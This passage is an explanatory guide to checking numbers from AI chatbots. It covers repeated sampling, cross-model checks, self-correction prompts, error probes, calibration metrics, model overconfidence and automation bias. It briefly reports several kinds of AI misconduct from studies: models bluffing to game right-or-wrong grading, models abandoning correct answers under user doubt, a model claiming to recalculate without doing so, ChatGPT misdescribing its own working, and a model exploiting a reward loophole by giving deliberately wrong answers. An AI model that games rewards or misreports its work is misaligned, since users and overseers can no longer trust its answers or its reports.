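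Dedicated calculators have done well in medicine. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports a study by Goodell and colleagues in which task-specific calculators cut the error rate of GPT-based systems from 64% to 4.8%, a better result than letting the models write code. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also tested 22 hand-written calculators. With the correct inputs, these were right in all 440 cases they covered, but they could not answer the other 660.

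A calculator can also contain the wrong formula. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had concerns about 16 of the 55 clinical formulas, including four that current guidelines had replaced. Many online calculators for a bookmaker's margin contain the same mistake a chatbot might make. It is therefore safer to use a calculator from the body that sets the rule and to check which year it applies to.

### Asking the same model several times

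A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. Repeated sampling uses this variation. The user pastes the same question into several new chats, without mentioning earlier answers, and accepts the most common result (majority voting).

Voting works well if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one run makes a mistake in another no more likely. If each of three runs is right 90% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is:

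0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

In the other 2.8% of cases, at least two runs are wrong. They can outvote a correct answer only if they give the same wrong number. If they differ, the user sees three different results and knows that something is wrong.

The third run is often unnecessary, because two matching answers already form a majority of three. With these figures, the first two runs would both be right 81% of the time, so the user would need only about 2.2 runs on average.

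But if the model is wrong 10% of the time because it misunderstands 10% of questions, it will make the same mistake in every run. A majority vote of three runs is then right 90% of the time, the same as a single run. In practice, models probably make both kinds of error. Suppose a model always uses the wrong method on 8% of questions and makes a random slip on 2.2% of the rest, so that a single run is right about 90% of the time. Voting removes nearly all the slips, but accuracy rises only to about 91.9%.

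Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed.

Agreement predicted correct answers better on competition mathematics problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the science questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation between agreement and correctness was about 0.55 on the mathematics problems and 0.30 on the science questions (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). A likely reason is that a multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, so mistakes often coincide, while wrong numerical answers can vary widely. This is encouraging for calculations, although these models are from 2025 and the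 questions were much harder than everyday sums.

### Asking a different model

A second model might not make the same mistakes as the first. The user pastes the original question into a chatbot from another company, again without the first answer. This takes a minute or two and may require a second account.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

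*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure of 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Polling a strong model together with weaker ones can therefore be less accurate than asking the strong model alone.

A second model's answer can still be useful when the models' errors overlap. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, are both wrong on 5% of questions, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. They agree on the right answer 85% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore wrong about 3.4% of the time, compared with 10% for one model alone. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers matched a third of the time when both were wrong,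 the figure would be 0.4%.

Those studies used multiple-choice questions, and matches are probably rarer when models write their own numbers. Two models that each make a slip will seldom arrive at the same wrong figure, but they always will if they use the same wrong formula. For example, if both subtract 1 from the overround to find the bookmaker's margin, both will get 4.8%. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence against a slip but much weaker evidence against a method error.

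### Why "are you sure?" is a weak check

The easiest way to ask for a second calculation is to question the answer in the same chat. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, tried something similar in an exchange he describes in Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), published in February. The problem was to find every set of digits A to E, with A not zero, for which

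ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20,320

Here ABCDE means a five-digit number, and different letters may stand for the same digit. Gasarch had found seven solutions by hand. The free version of ChatGPT found five and presented them as the only solutions.

ChatGPT had correctly reduced part of the problem to 8D + E = 64. It found D = 8 and E = 0 but missed D = 7 and E = 8. The same equation came up twice, which explains both missing solutions. ChatGPT put its five solutions back into the original sum, and all five worked. Working backwards like this tests only the solutions already listed, so it can't show that one is missing.

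When Gasarch named a missing solution, ChatGPT apologised, said that it had now run a program to try every combination, and listed all seven. It attributed the omission to an oversight in working through the cases by hand. That may be true, but a model's account of its own working is weak evidence. This account also miscounted the seven solutions, describing them as two that Gasarch had named, one more, and the five from its first list, which adds up to eight.

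Gasarch could name a missing solution because he had already solved the problem. A non-expert could only have asked whether ChatGPT was sure. Running code at the start would have been more useful. When Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow gave the problem to a paid version of ChatGPT, it wrote a program and found all seven solutions.

Asking "are you sure?" adds no information about the calculation, and the old answer stays in the text from which the model continues. The question also hints that the user thinks the answer is wrong. A model may therefore repeat a wrong answer or abandon a right one. The overall effect on accuracy is

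change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. Asking helps only if a is below c ÷ (c + k). A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how often small models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones after being told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones when it had room for a long reply, which raised its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. With very short replies, there was no clear gain. On school science questions, it corrected 50% and abandoned 4%. At those rates, asking would stop helping once initial accuracy passed 93%, and a model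 that was right 98% of the time would lose about 2.5 percentage points.

Results on arithmetic are mixed too. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked open models to revise their answers to school maths problems, and accuracy fell in 10 of 28 cases. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17% to 43%, even though it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92%, then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones.

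In a test from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), models updated two running totals over many rounds and said whether one passed a threshold. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation in writing, and usually reached the right answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and a mild opposing opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, after correctly working through 54 rounds, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value.

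Asking for a specific check should work better than expressing doubt. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their answers to logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check against every condition. The review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and made very few right answers wrong. For a calculation, the user could ask the model to substitute the result back into the original problem and write out each step.

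It may also help to paste the working into a new chat and present it as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models missed an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside.

A new chat won't help if the model lacks the information it needs. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 factual errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least 75%, but a user who needs to ask can't supply it. The model could likewise repeat an invented input, such as the wrong tax allowance, in a new chat.

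### Error detectors inside the model

A company that runs a model can look for signs of error in the model's internal activity, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't see. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, just before it answered three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether the answer would be right.

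The best probes were over 90% accurate on a set in which half the answers were wrong. Other probes could often read the correct digit from the model's activity even when the model then wrote a different one. Probes trained on these sums were also about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems.

The researchers then used a probe to choose which steps the model should redo. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording, the model fixed about 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. The probe was much better at finding errors than the model was at fixing them, so a provider might do better to send flagged steps to a calculator.

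The setting was narrow. The three-digit sums all had totals below 1,000, and the probes covered only the hundreds digit. The word problems used only addition, and the model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format. The researchers got similar results with subtraction and with a second small model, but did not test multiplication or division.

The probe's 90% figure would also mean less in a product whose answers are mostly right, because false alarms would outnumber real errors, as they can when users check sums themselves. If 2% of answers were wrong, about five in six of its warnings would be false.

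In later work, Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to factual questions and applied it further into the conversation. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when the model stuck to a wrong one. It seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true. This pattern did not hold up on four of the other models, and the questions were not arithmetic, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it suggests that a provider should test a probe in the kind of conversation where they will use it.

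### Choosing a method

The right method depends first on the kind of error the user fears, and then on how much a mistake would cost.

| Error feared | If little depends on the answer | If a mistake would be costly |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in a short calculation | A pocket calculator | A spreadsheet, with inputs typed from the original documents |
| Slip in a long calculation | Code, with its output visible | Code and a separate spreadsheet |
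| Wrong formula | A strong model from another company | An official calculator or published example, then a qualified person if doubt remains |
| Wrong input | The original document | The original document, and a second source for any figure the model supplied |
| Missing case or solution | Code that tries every possibility | The same, after testing it on a smaller problem with a known answer |

Repeated sampling is mainly useful when code and a calculator are both unavailable, since it reduces slips but not shared misconceptions.

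The expected loss from a wrong answer is a rough guide to how much effort to spend checking it. If an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost £50, the expected loss is £1, which justifies a minute with a calculator but not an hour with a spreadsheet. If the mistake would cost £17,500, as the pension tax error in Saturn's study could have, the expected loss is £350, which easily justifies an hour with an official calculator or a fee for professional advice.

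## Using the model's stated confidence

The more likely an answer is to be wrong, the more checking it deserves. The quickest way to estimate that likelihood is to ask the model, for example by adding "Give the probability that this is correct, from 0 to 100" to the question. To interpret a reply of 95%, the user needs to know how often the model has been right when it gave similar figures.

### How forecasters score confidence

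Weather forecasters faced this problem before language models existed. One dry day doesn't prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, so statisticians judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on.

A reliability diagram groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

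The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reduces the record to one number. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over N answers:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (p − y)²

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and states 95% confidence every time. Each right answer scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one scores 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. If the model had stated 80% every time, the same answers would have averaged a better (lower) score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

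Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is p but states q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by stating p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The answers at 80% are calibrated, but the user still can't tell which 20 are wrong. That takes discrimination, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two:

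Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calculating the parts starts with grouping the answers by stated confidence. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the overall share of wrong answers, here 0.8 × 0.2, and doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

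The last row of the table adds a model that also gets 80 answers right. Its stated confidence is 98% for 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62% for the other 50, of which 31 are right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| 80% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 98% for half, 62% for half | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.16 | 0.1276 |

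If a user of the last model checked only the 50 less confident answers, they would find 19 of the 20 errors with half the work.

The log score, the log-loss used earlier to compare football forecasts, is also proper. For a stated confidence p, it is −ln(p) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. The 100 answers average 0.64 if the model states 95% confidence in each and 0.50 if it states 80%. The log score penalises extreme confidence much more heavily than the Brier score, which never exceeds 1. A wrong answer scores 3.0 at 95% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinity at 100%.

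Research on language models most often reports the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, without squaring:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The ECE is 0.15 for the first model in the table and 0 for the other two, so it can't distinguish a model that flags its errors from one that always states 80% confidence. The ECE also changes with the choice of groups, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns.

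AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The first two models in the table score 0.5 and the last scores 0.78.

### What a track record can correct

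Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who learn to be calibrated. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained. A chatbot's user rarely gets such feedback, because they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one without checking it.

Older chatbots also failed to correct their confidence after attempting a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people and chatbots estimated their own scores before and after several tasks. People were overconfident but usually lowered their estimates afterwards. In a drawing-recognition game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

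The user can instead correct the model's stated confidence themselves, by recording it each time they check an answer and then reading each figure as the share of answers given with that confidence that proved right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the correction can be. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They later excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated.

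| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, but its stated chances implied that it would solve about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. The AUROC was 0.71, so the stated chances were still useful for choosing which problems to try first. A mathematician with this record should read a stated 85% as a chance of roughly three in eight.

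Even that corrected figure is rough, because with only eight problems in the group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%. A short run of successes is also weak evidence. A model that is right 74% of the time will get ten answers in a row right about one time in 20, so ten correct answers don't establish that a model is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence.

A track record is also weaker evidence about the next answer than it seems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration is a property of a population of answers. The monthly payment that a chatbot has just calculated is either right or wrong, and "80%" only describes how often similar answers have been right. That figure therefore depends on which answers count as similar. A record built on percentage calculations may not apply to pension tax, and an update to the model can make the record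 out of date.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models on spotting unsupported statements and found that calibration depended more on the set of questions than on the model. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence was 18 percentage points above its accuracy overall, but 31 points above it on one type of question.

The choice of answers to check can distort the record too. If users check only answers that look odd, they will find a higher error rate than usual and conclude that the model is less reliable than it is. Checking every fifth answer, whatever it looks like, avoids this.

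### Models trust an answer more when it is their own

Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers make a chatbot. They start with a base model, which continues text, and then train it further to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D.

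Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points. Together, the two changes took the average ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked them to state their confidence.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed each tuned model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The identically worded answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. On a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the gap was 27 points.

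The bias also appeared on school maths problems, averaging 10 points when models stated their confidence as a percentage. It ranged from 30 points for the smaller Llama model to less than one for the larger Qwen model. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, stated confidence 11 points higher for its own answers to exam questions.

Models can be more confident in their own answers than in the user's, even though chatbots often agree too readily with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would fit the earlier finding that models often overlook errors in their own output.

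The researchers propose putting the question and answer together in a user message before asking for a confidence figure. On the exam questions, this lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. But it lowered confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, and the researchers saw no clear separation between the two. The change therefore makes the confidence figures more realistic but does little to show which answers are wrong.

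### Confidence that adds up to more than 100%

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked separately for the model's confidence in each of the four options for an exam question. Exactly one option was right, so the four figures should have totalled 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked. When the options came from the user, it ranged from about 135% to 243%.

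The probabilities implied by betting odds also add up to more than 100%, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not make this comparison. Totals of 198% and 315% correspond to overrounds of 1.98 and 3.15, compared with 1.048 for the football match. Bookmakers add the excess deliberately, whereas a model's excess probably arises because it assigns confidence to each answer without accounting for the others.

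Suppose a model gives four options 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%, which total 200%. If someone treated these as fair prices for four bets, each paying £1 if its option is right, they would spend £2 on the set and always get back £1. Dividing each figure by the total, as with betting odds, gives 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. These figures are coherent, meaning no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

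Dividing by the total makes the four figures add up to 100%, but it doesn't make them calibrated. A figure of 45% for the first option is much too low if that option turns out to be right in 70% of such cases, and too high if it is right in 30%. Past results are needed to check whether the figures match how often each option is right.

Normalising also needs a complete list of possible answers, which most calculations don't have. Suppose a model gives 90% to a monthly loan payment of £193.33 and, in another chat, 60% to £183.33 for the same loan. Normalising would give 60% and 40%, leaving no chance that the payment is a third amount. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical for language models. The raw total of 150% is still a useful warning, since the probabilities of two different payments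 can't add up to more than 100%.

A debate also has only two outcomes, so the two sides' chances of winning should total 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue against one another in 60 debates and privately state their chances of winning. By the final round, these averaged 83% for each side, or about 167% per debate. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, giving themselves a 65% chance on average.

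In another version, the models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Their average estimate started at 50% but still rose to 57%. These were older models, and the winner of a debate is more a matter of opinion than the answer to a sum, but the study shows that a long exchange can make a model more confident without giving it a reason to be.

### When words and actions don't match the number

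Chatbots often express confidence in words that people may understand differently. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how people and models such as GPT-4 translate words like "maybe" and "probably" into percentages. People and models largely agreed on extreme words such as "impossible" but differed on vaguer ones. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean an 80% chance while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' estimates also shifted when the researchers wrote the prompt in Chinese instead of English, or changed "he" to "she".

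In Kejriwal's example, a reader would underestimate the model's confidence. If the model were overconfident by 15 points, the two errors would cancel out, but a user can't count on that. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number removes the reader's error.

A model's stated confidence may conflict with what it does next. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then gave them the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that puts an event at 70% when the market's odds imply 50% should bet that it will happen. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more than half the time.

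Most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they could do the calculation. The market's odds may have changed their estimates, especially since the prompt described the market as fair. That could explain small bets, but it is a weaker explanation for so many bets on the opposite side.

Pal and colleagues also told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should keep its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. On a scale from −1 (always the reverse) to 1 (perfectly consistent), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Every model scored at least 0.57 on school maths problems, so in arithmetic the models were more likely to keep an answer when their confidence in it was higher. In this test, the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers, not from a stated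 number.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the predictions of models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence more closely than the previous generation's did. The task was judging whether a text was faithful to its source, so the result may not extend to betting or arithmetic.

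### Why training rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model gets a higher expected score by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers teach models to bluff by training them to do well on such tests, much as exams teach students to. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

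They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking off t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing at 80% confidence loses 1 point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9).

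The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but the formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain points on average by answering whenever it was more than 67% sure.

A user can put the same rule in a question, but a model may not follow it, and Kalai and colleagues do not assume that existing models will. Their argument explains why a model answers when it should admit doubt, which is slightly different from why the percentage it states is too high. A more direct explanation for the high percentage is that the usual training for reasoning models does not reward or penalize it, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model had good reason to trust.

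### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed that reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewards it with

y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence, then honestly stating its chance p of being right gives an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, rather than a bad one it admits to. With a log penalty instead, a model less than about 65% confident would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. At 50% confidence, for example, an honest answer would earn 0.5 −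 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

On mathematics problems, RLCR gave a small Qwen model an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The model trained on those multi-paragraph questions had an average ECE of 0.21 on subjects outside its training, which is half that of ordinary training but still large.

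*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning* (2026) compared different rewards on hard mathematics problems, using an even smaller Qwen model.

| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 75.5% | 0.238 | 0.52 |
| Right answers and a good Brier score | 74.8% | 0.051 | 0.72 |
| Right answers and a good log score | 69.8% | 0.142 | 0.77 |
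| A good Brier score only | 0.01% | 0.005 | Not given |

The model rewarded only for right answers stated about 99% confidence on average, and its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score fixed much of the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding the log score reduced accuracy, as expected from the argument above. The reward for the model in the last row had a loophole that led it to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. The model was therefore useless, even though it was nearly perfectly calibrated.

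Ordinary training sometimes lowers the ECE. In the mathematics test by Damani and colleagues, the ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, probably because the model got more problems right while its stated confidence stayed the same. But the AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so the stated confidence became no better than chance at picking out errors. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), ordinary training also lowered the ECE on one set of mathematics problems, from 0.48 to 0.35 for a Llama model, but raised it slightly on a harder set. A developer who reported only the ECE could present such training as an improvement in calibration.

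These experiments used small models, and users can't assume that their chatbot had similar training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### How well calibrated the newest models are

In early 2025, leading models were badly calibrated on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported calibration errors above 80 percentage points for models that got fewer than 10% of its questions right. Newer models have improved greatly, but not all in the same way.

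*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for calculations. It tested 15 models released up to early 2026, and one of its four categories was high-precision mathematics. In a sample question, the model must multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number. Since √867 is 29.4448..., the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. Rounding √867 to 29.445 first would change the digit to 5 and the answer to 107.

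All the models were accurate and well calibrated on these questions except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model that did badly on both measures. Over all four categories, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.367, compared with 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.105 for a person with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, so Flash-Lite's stated confidence was less useful than having no confidence estimate.

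Most figures for late-2026 models come from other tasks. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models how land had changed over four decades of satellite records. Some answers could be computed from the records, and others required a map.

| Model | Average confidence, computed answers | Share right | Average confidence, map answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
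| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 95.9% | 62% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |

The Claude models were underconfident by more than 20 points on computed answers. Gemini 3 Flash was close to calibrated on computed answers but overconfident by 25 points on maps, because its confidence hardly fell when its accuracy did. A user who subtracted 15 points from every stated figure to allow for overconfidence would push the Claude models' figures on computed answers even further below their actual accuracy.

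The accuracy of high-confidence answers also varied by model. GPT-6 Astra stated at least 90% confidence in 45.4% of its runs and was right in 98.9% of those. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time it stated at least 90%, but it did so in only 1.9% of its runs, so a user who trusted only those answers would have to check nearly everything.

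The differences between companies also appear in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where models had to name the author of a text. Stated confidence averaged 14.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was right 16.9% of the time, 22.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, which was right 14.8% of the time, and 43% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was right 5% of the time.

Calibration can change quickly between releases, and good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, some by nearly 30 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points. But GPT-6 Sol, a later model, was 16 points overconfident in the test of unsupported statements.

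Reading figures from charts is closer to everyday work with numbers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models short questions about charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. A user who saw only the stated confidence would have had no reason to prefer either model. Sánchez works for a company and did the study alone, but the gap in accuracy is too large to be explained by rounding.

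None of these tests measured the newest models' confidence in ordinary arithmetic. At a high reasoning setting, the leading models make so few errors in ordinary arithmetic that a stated confidence of 95% would probably be too low. Overconfidence is more likely to do damage on harder questions, where the formula or the inputs are in doubt.

### A procedure for using stated confidence

1. **Start a new conversation.** Put the question and the answer in one message, without saying that the model produced the answer. For the loan, this could be: "Someone calculated that the monthly payment on £10,000 over five years at 6% a year is £183.33." A new chat also leaves behind any long exchange that may have raised the model's confidence.
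2. **Ask for a number.** Request the probability that the answer is correct, from 0 to 100. It is better still to ask separately about the inputs, the formula and the arithmetic. A model could be rightly certain of its division and still have used the wrong tax-free allowance.
3. **Correct the number with a track record.** Use past answers from the same model, at the same setting, to the same kind of question. If answers stated at 95% have been right 80% of the time, read 95% as 80%. Without a record, treat the number only as a rough guide to which answers to check first.
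4. **Check the least confident answers first.** A low figure is a good reason to look again, though with an underconfident model most of the answers it flags will be right. If the model recalculates the payment and gets £193.33, that disagreement is more useful than any percentage.
5. **Never let a high figure replace a check.** GPT-6 Astra was wrong in about 1 in 90 of the satellite answers to which it gave at least 90%. That is too often to rely on when a mistake would be costly.

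## Why people accept wrong numbers, and what helps them notice

Checks and confidence figures help only people who take the time to use them, and many don't. Psychologists documented this habit in aviation long before ChatGPT.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A borrower who budgets for the £183.33 a month that a chatbot gave, when the payment will be £193.33, makes an error of commission. When Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 tax-free allowance, ChatGPT and Copilot didn't mention that the limit was £20,000. A saver who then assumed the £25,000 figure was right would have made an error of omission. The same error can happen whenever someone asks a chatbot to check a bill or a spreadsheet.

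Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both errors mainly by attention. People with several things to do have to divide their attention, and they can save some by watching a usually reliable machine less closely. They call this complacency and find that it occurs when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one. A borrower comparing four lenders may not divide £10,000 by 60, even if they know how.

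On this account, knowing how to check a number doesn't help much when a person's attention is elsewhere. That fits findings in the review that both experts and beginners show complacency and automation bias, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Users often have good reason not to check every answer. If a model is right 98% of the time, a user who checks everything will confirm about 49 correct answers for every error found. The harm comes from over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers, so a good safeguard helps users pick out the answers most likely to need checking.

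The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites evidence from medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and reports that evidence from tasks using generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. People may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own, a belief non-experts often have good reason to hold.

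### Students with a rigged calculator

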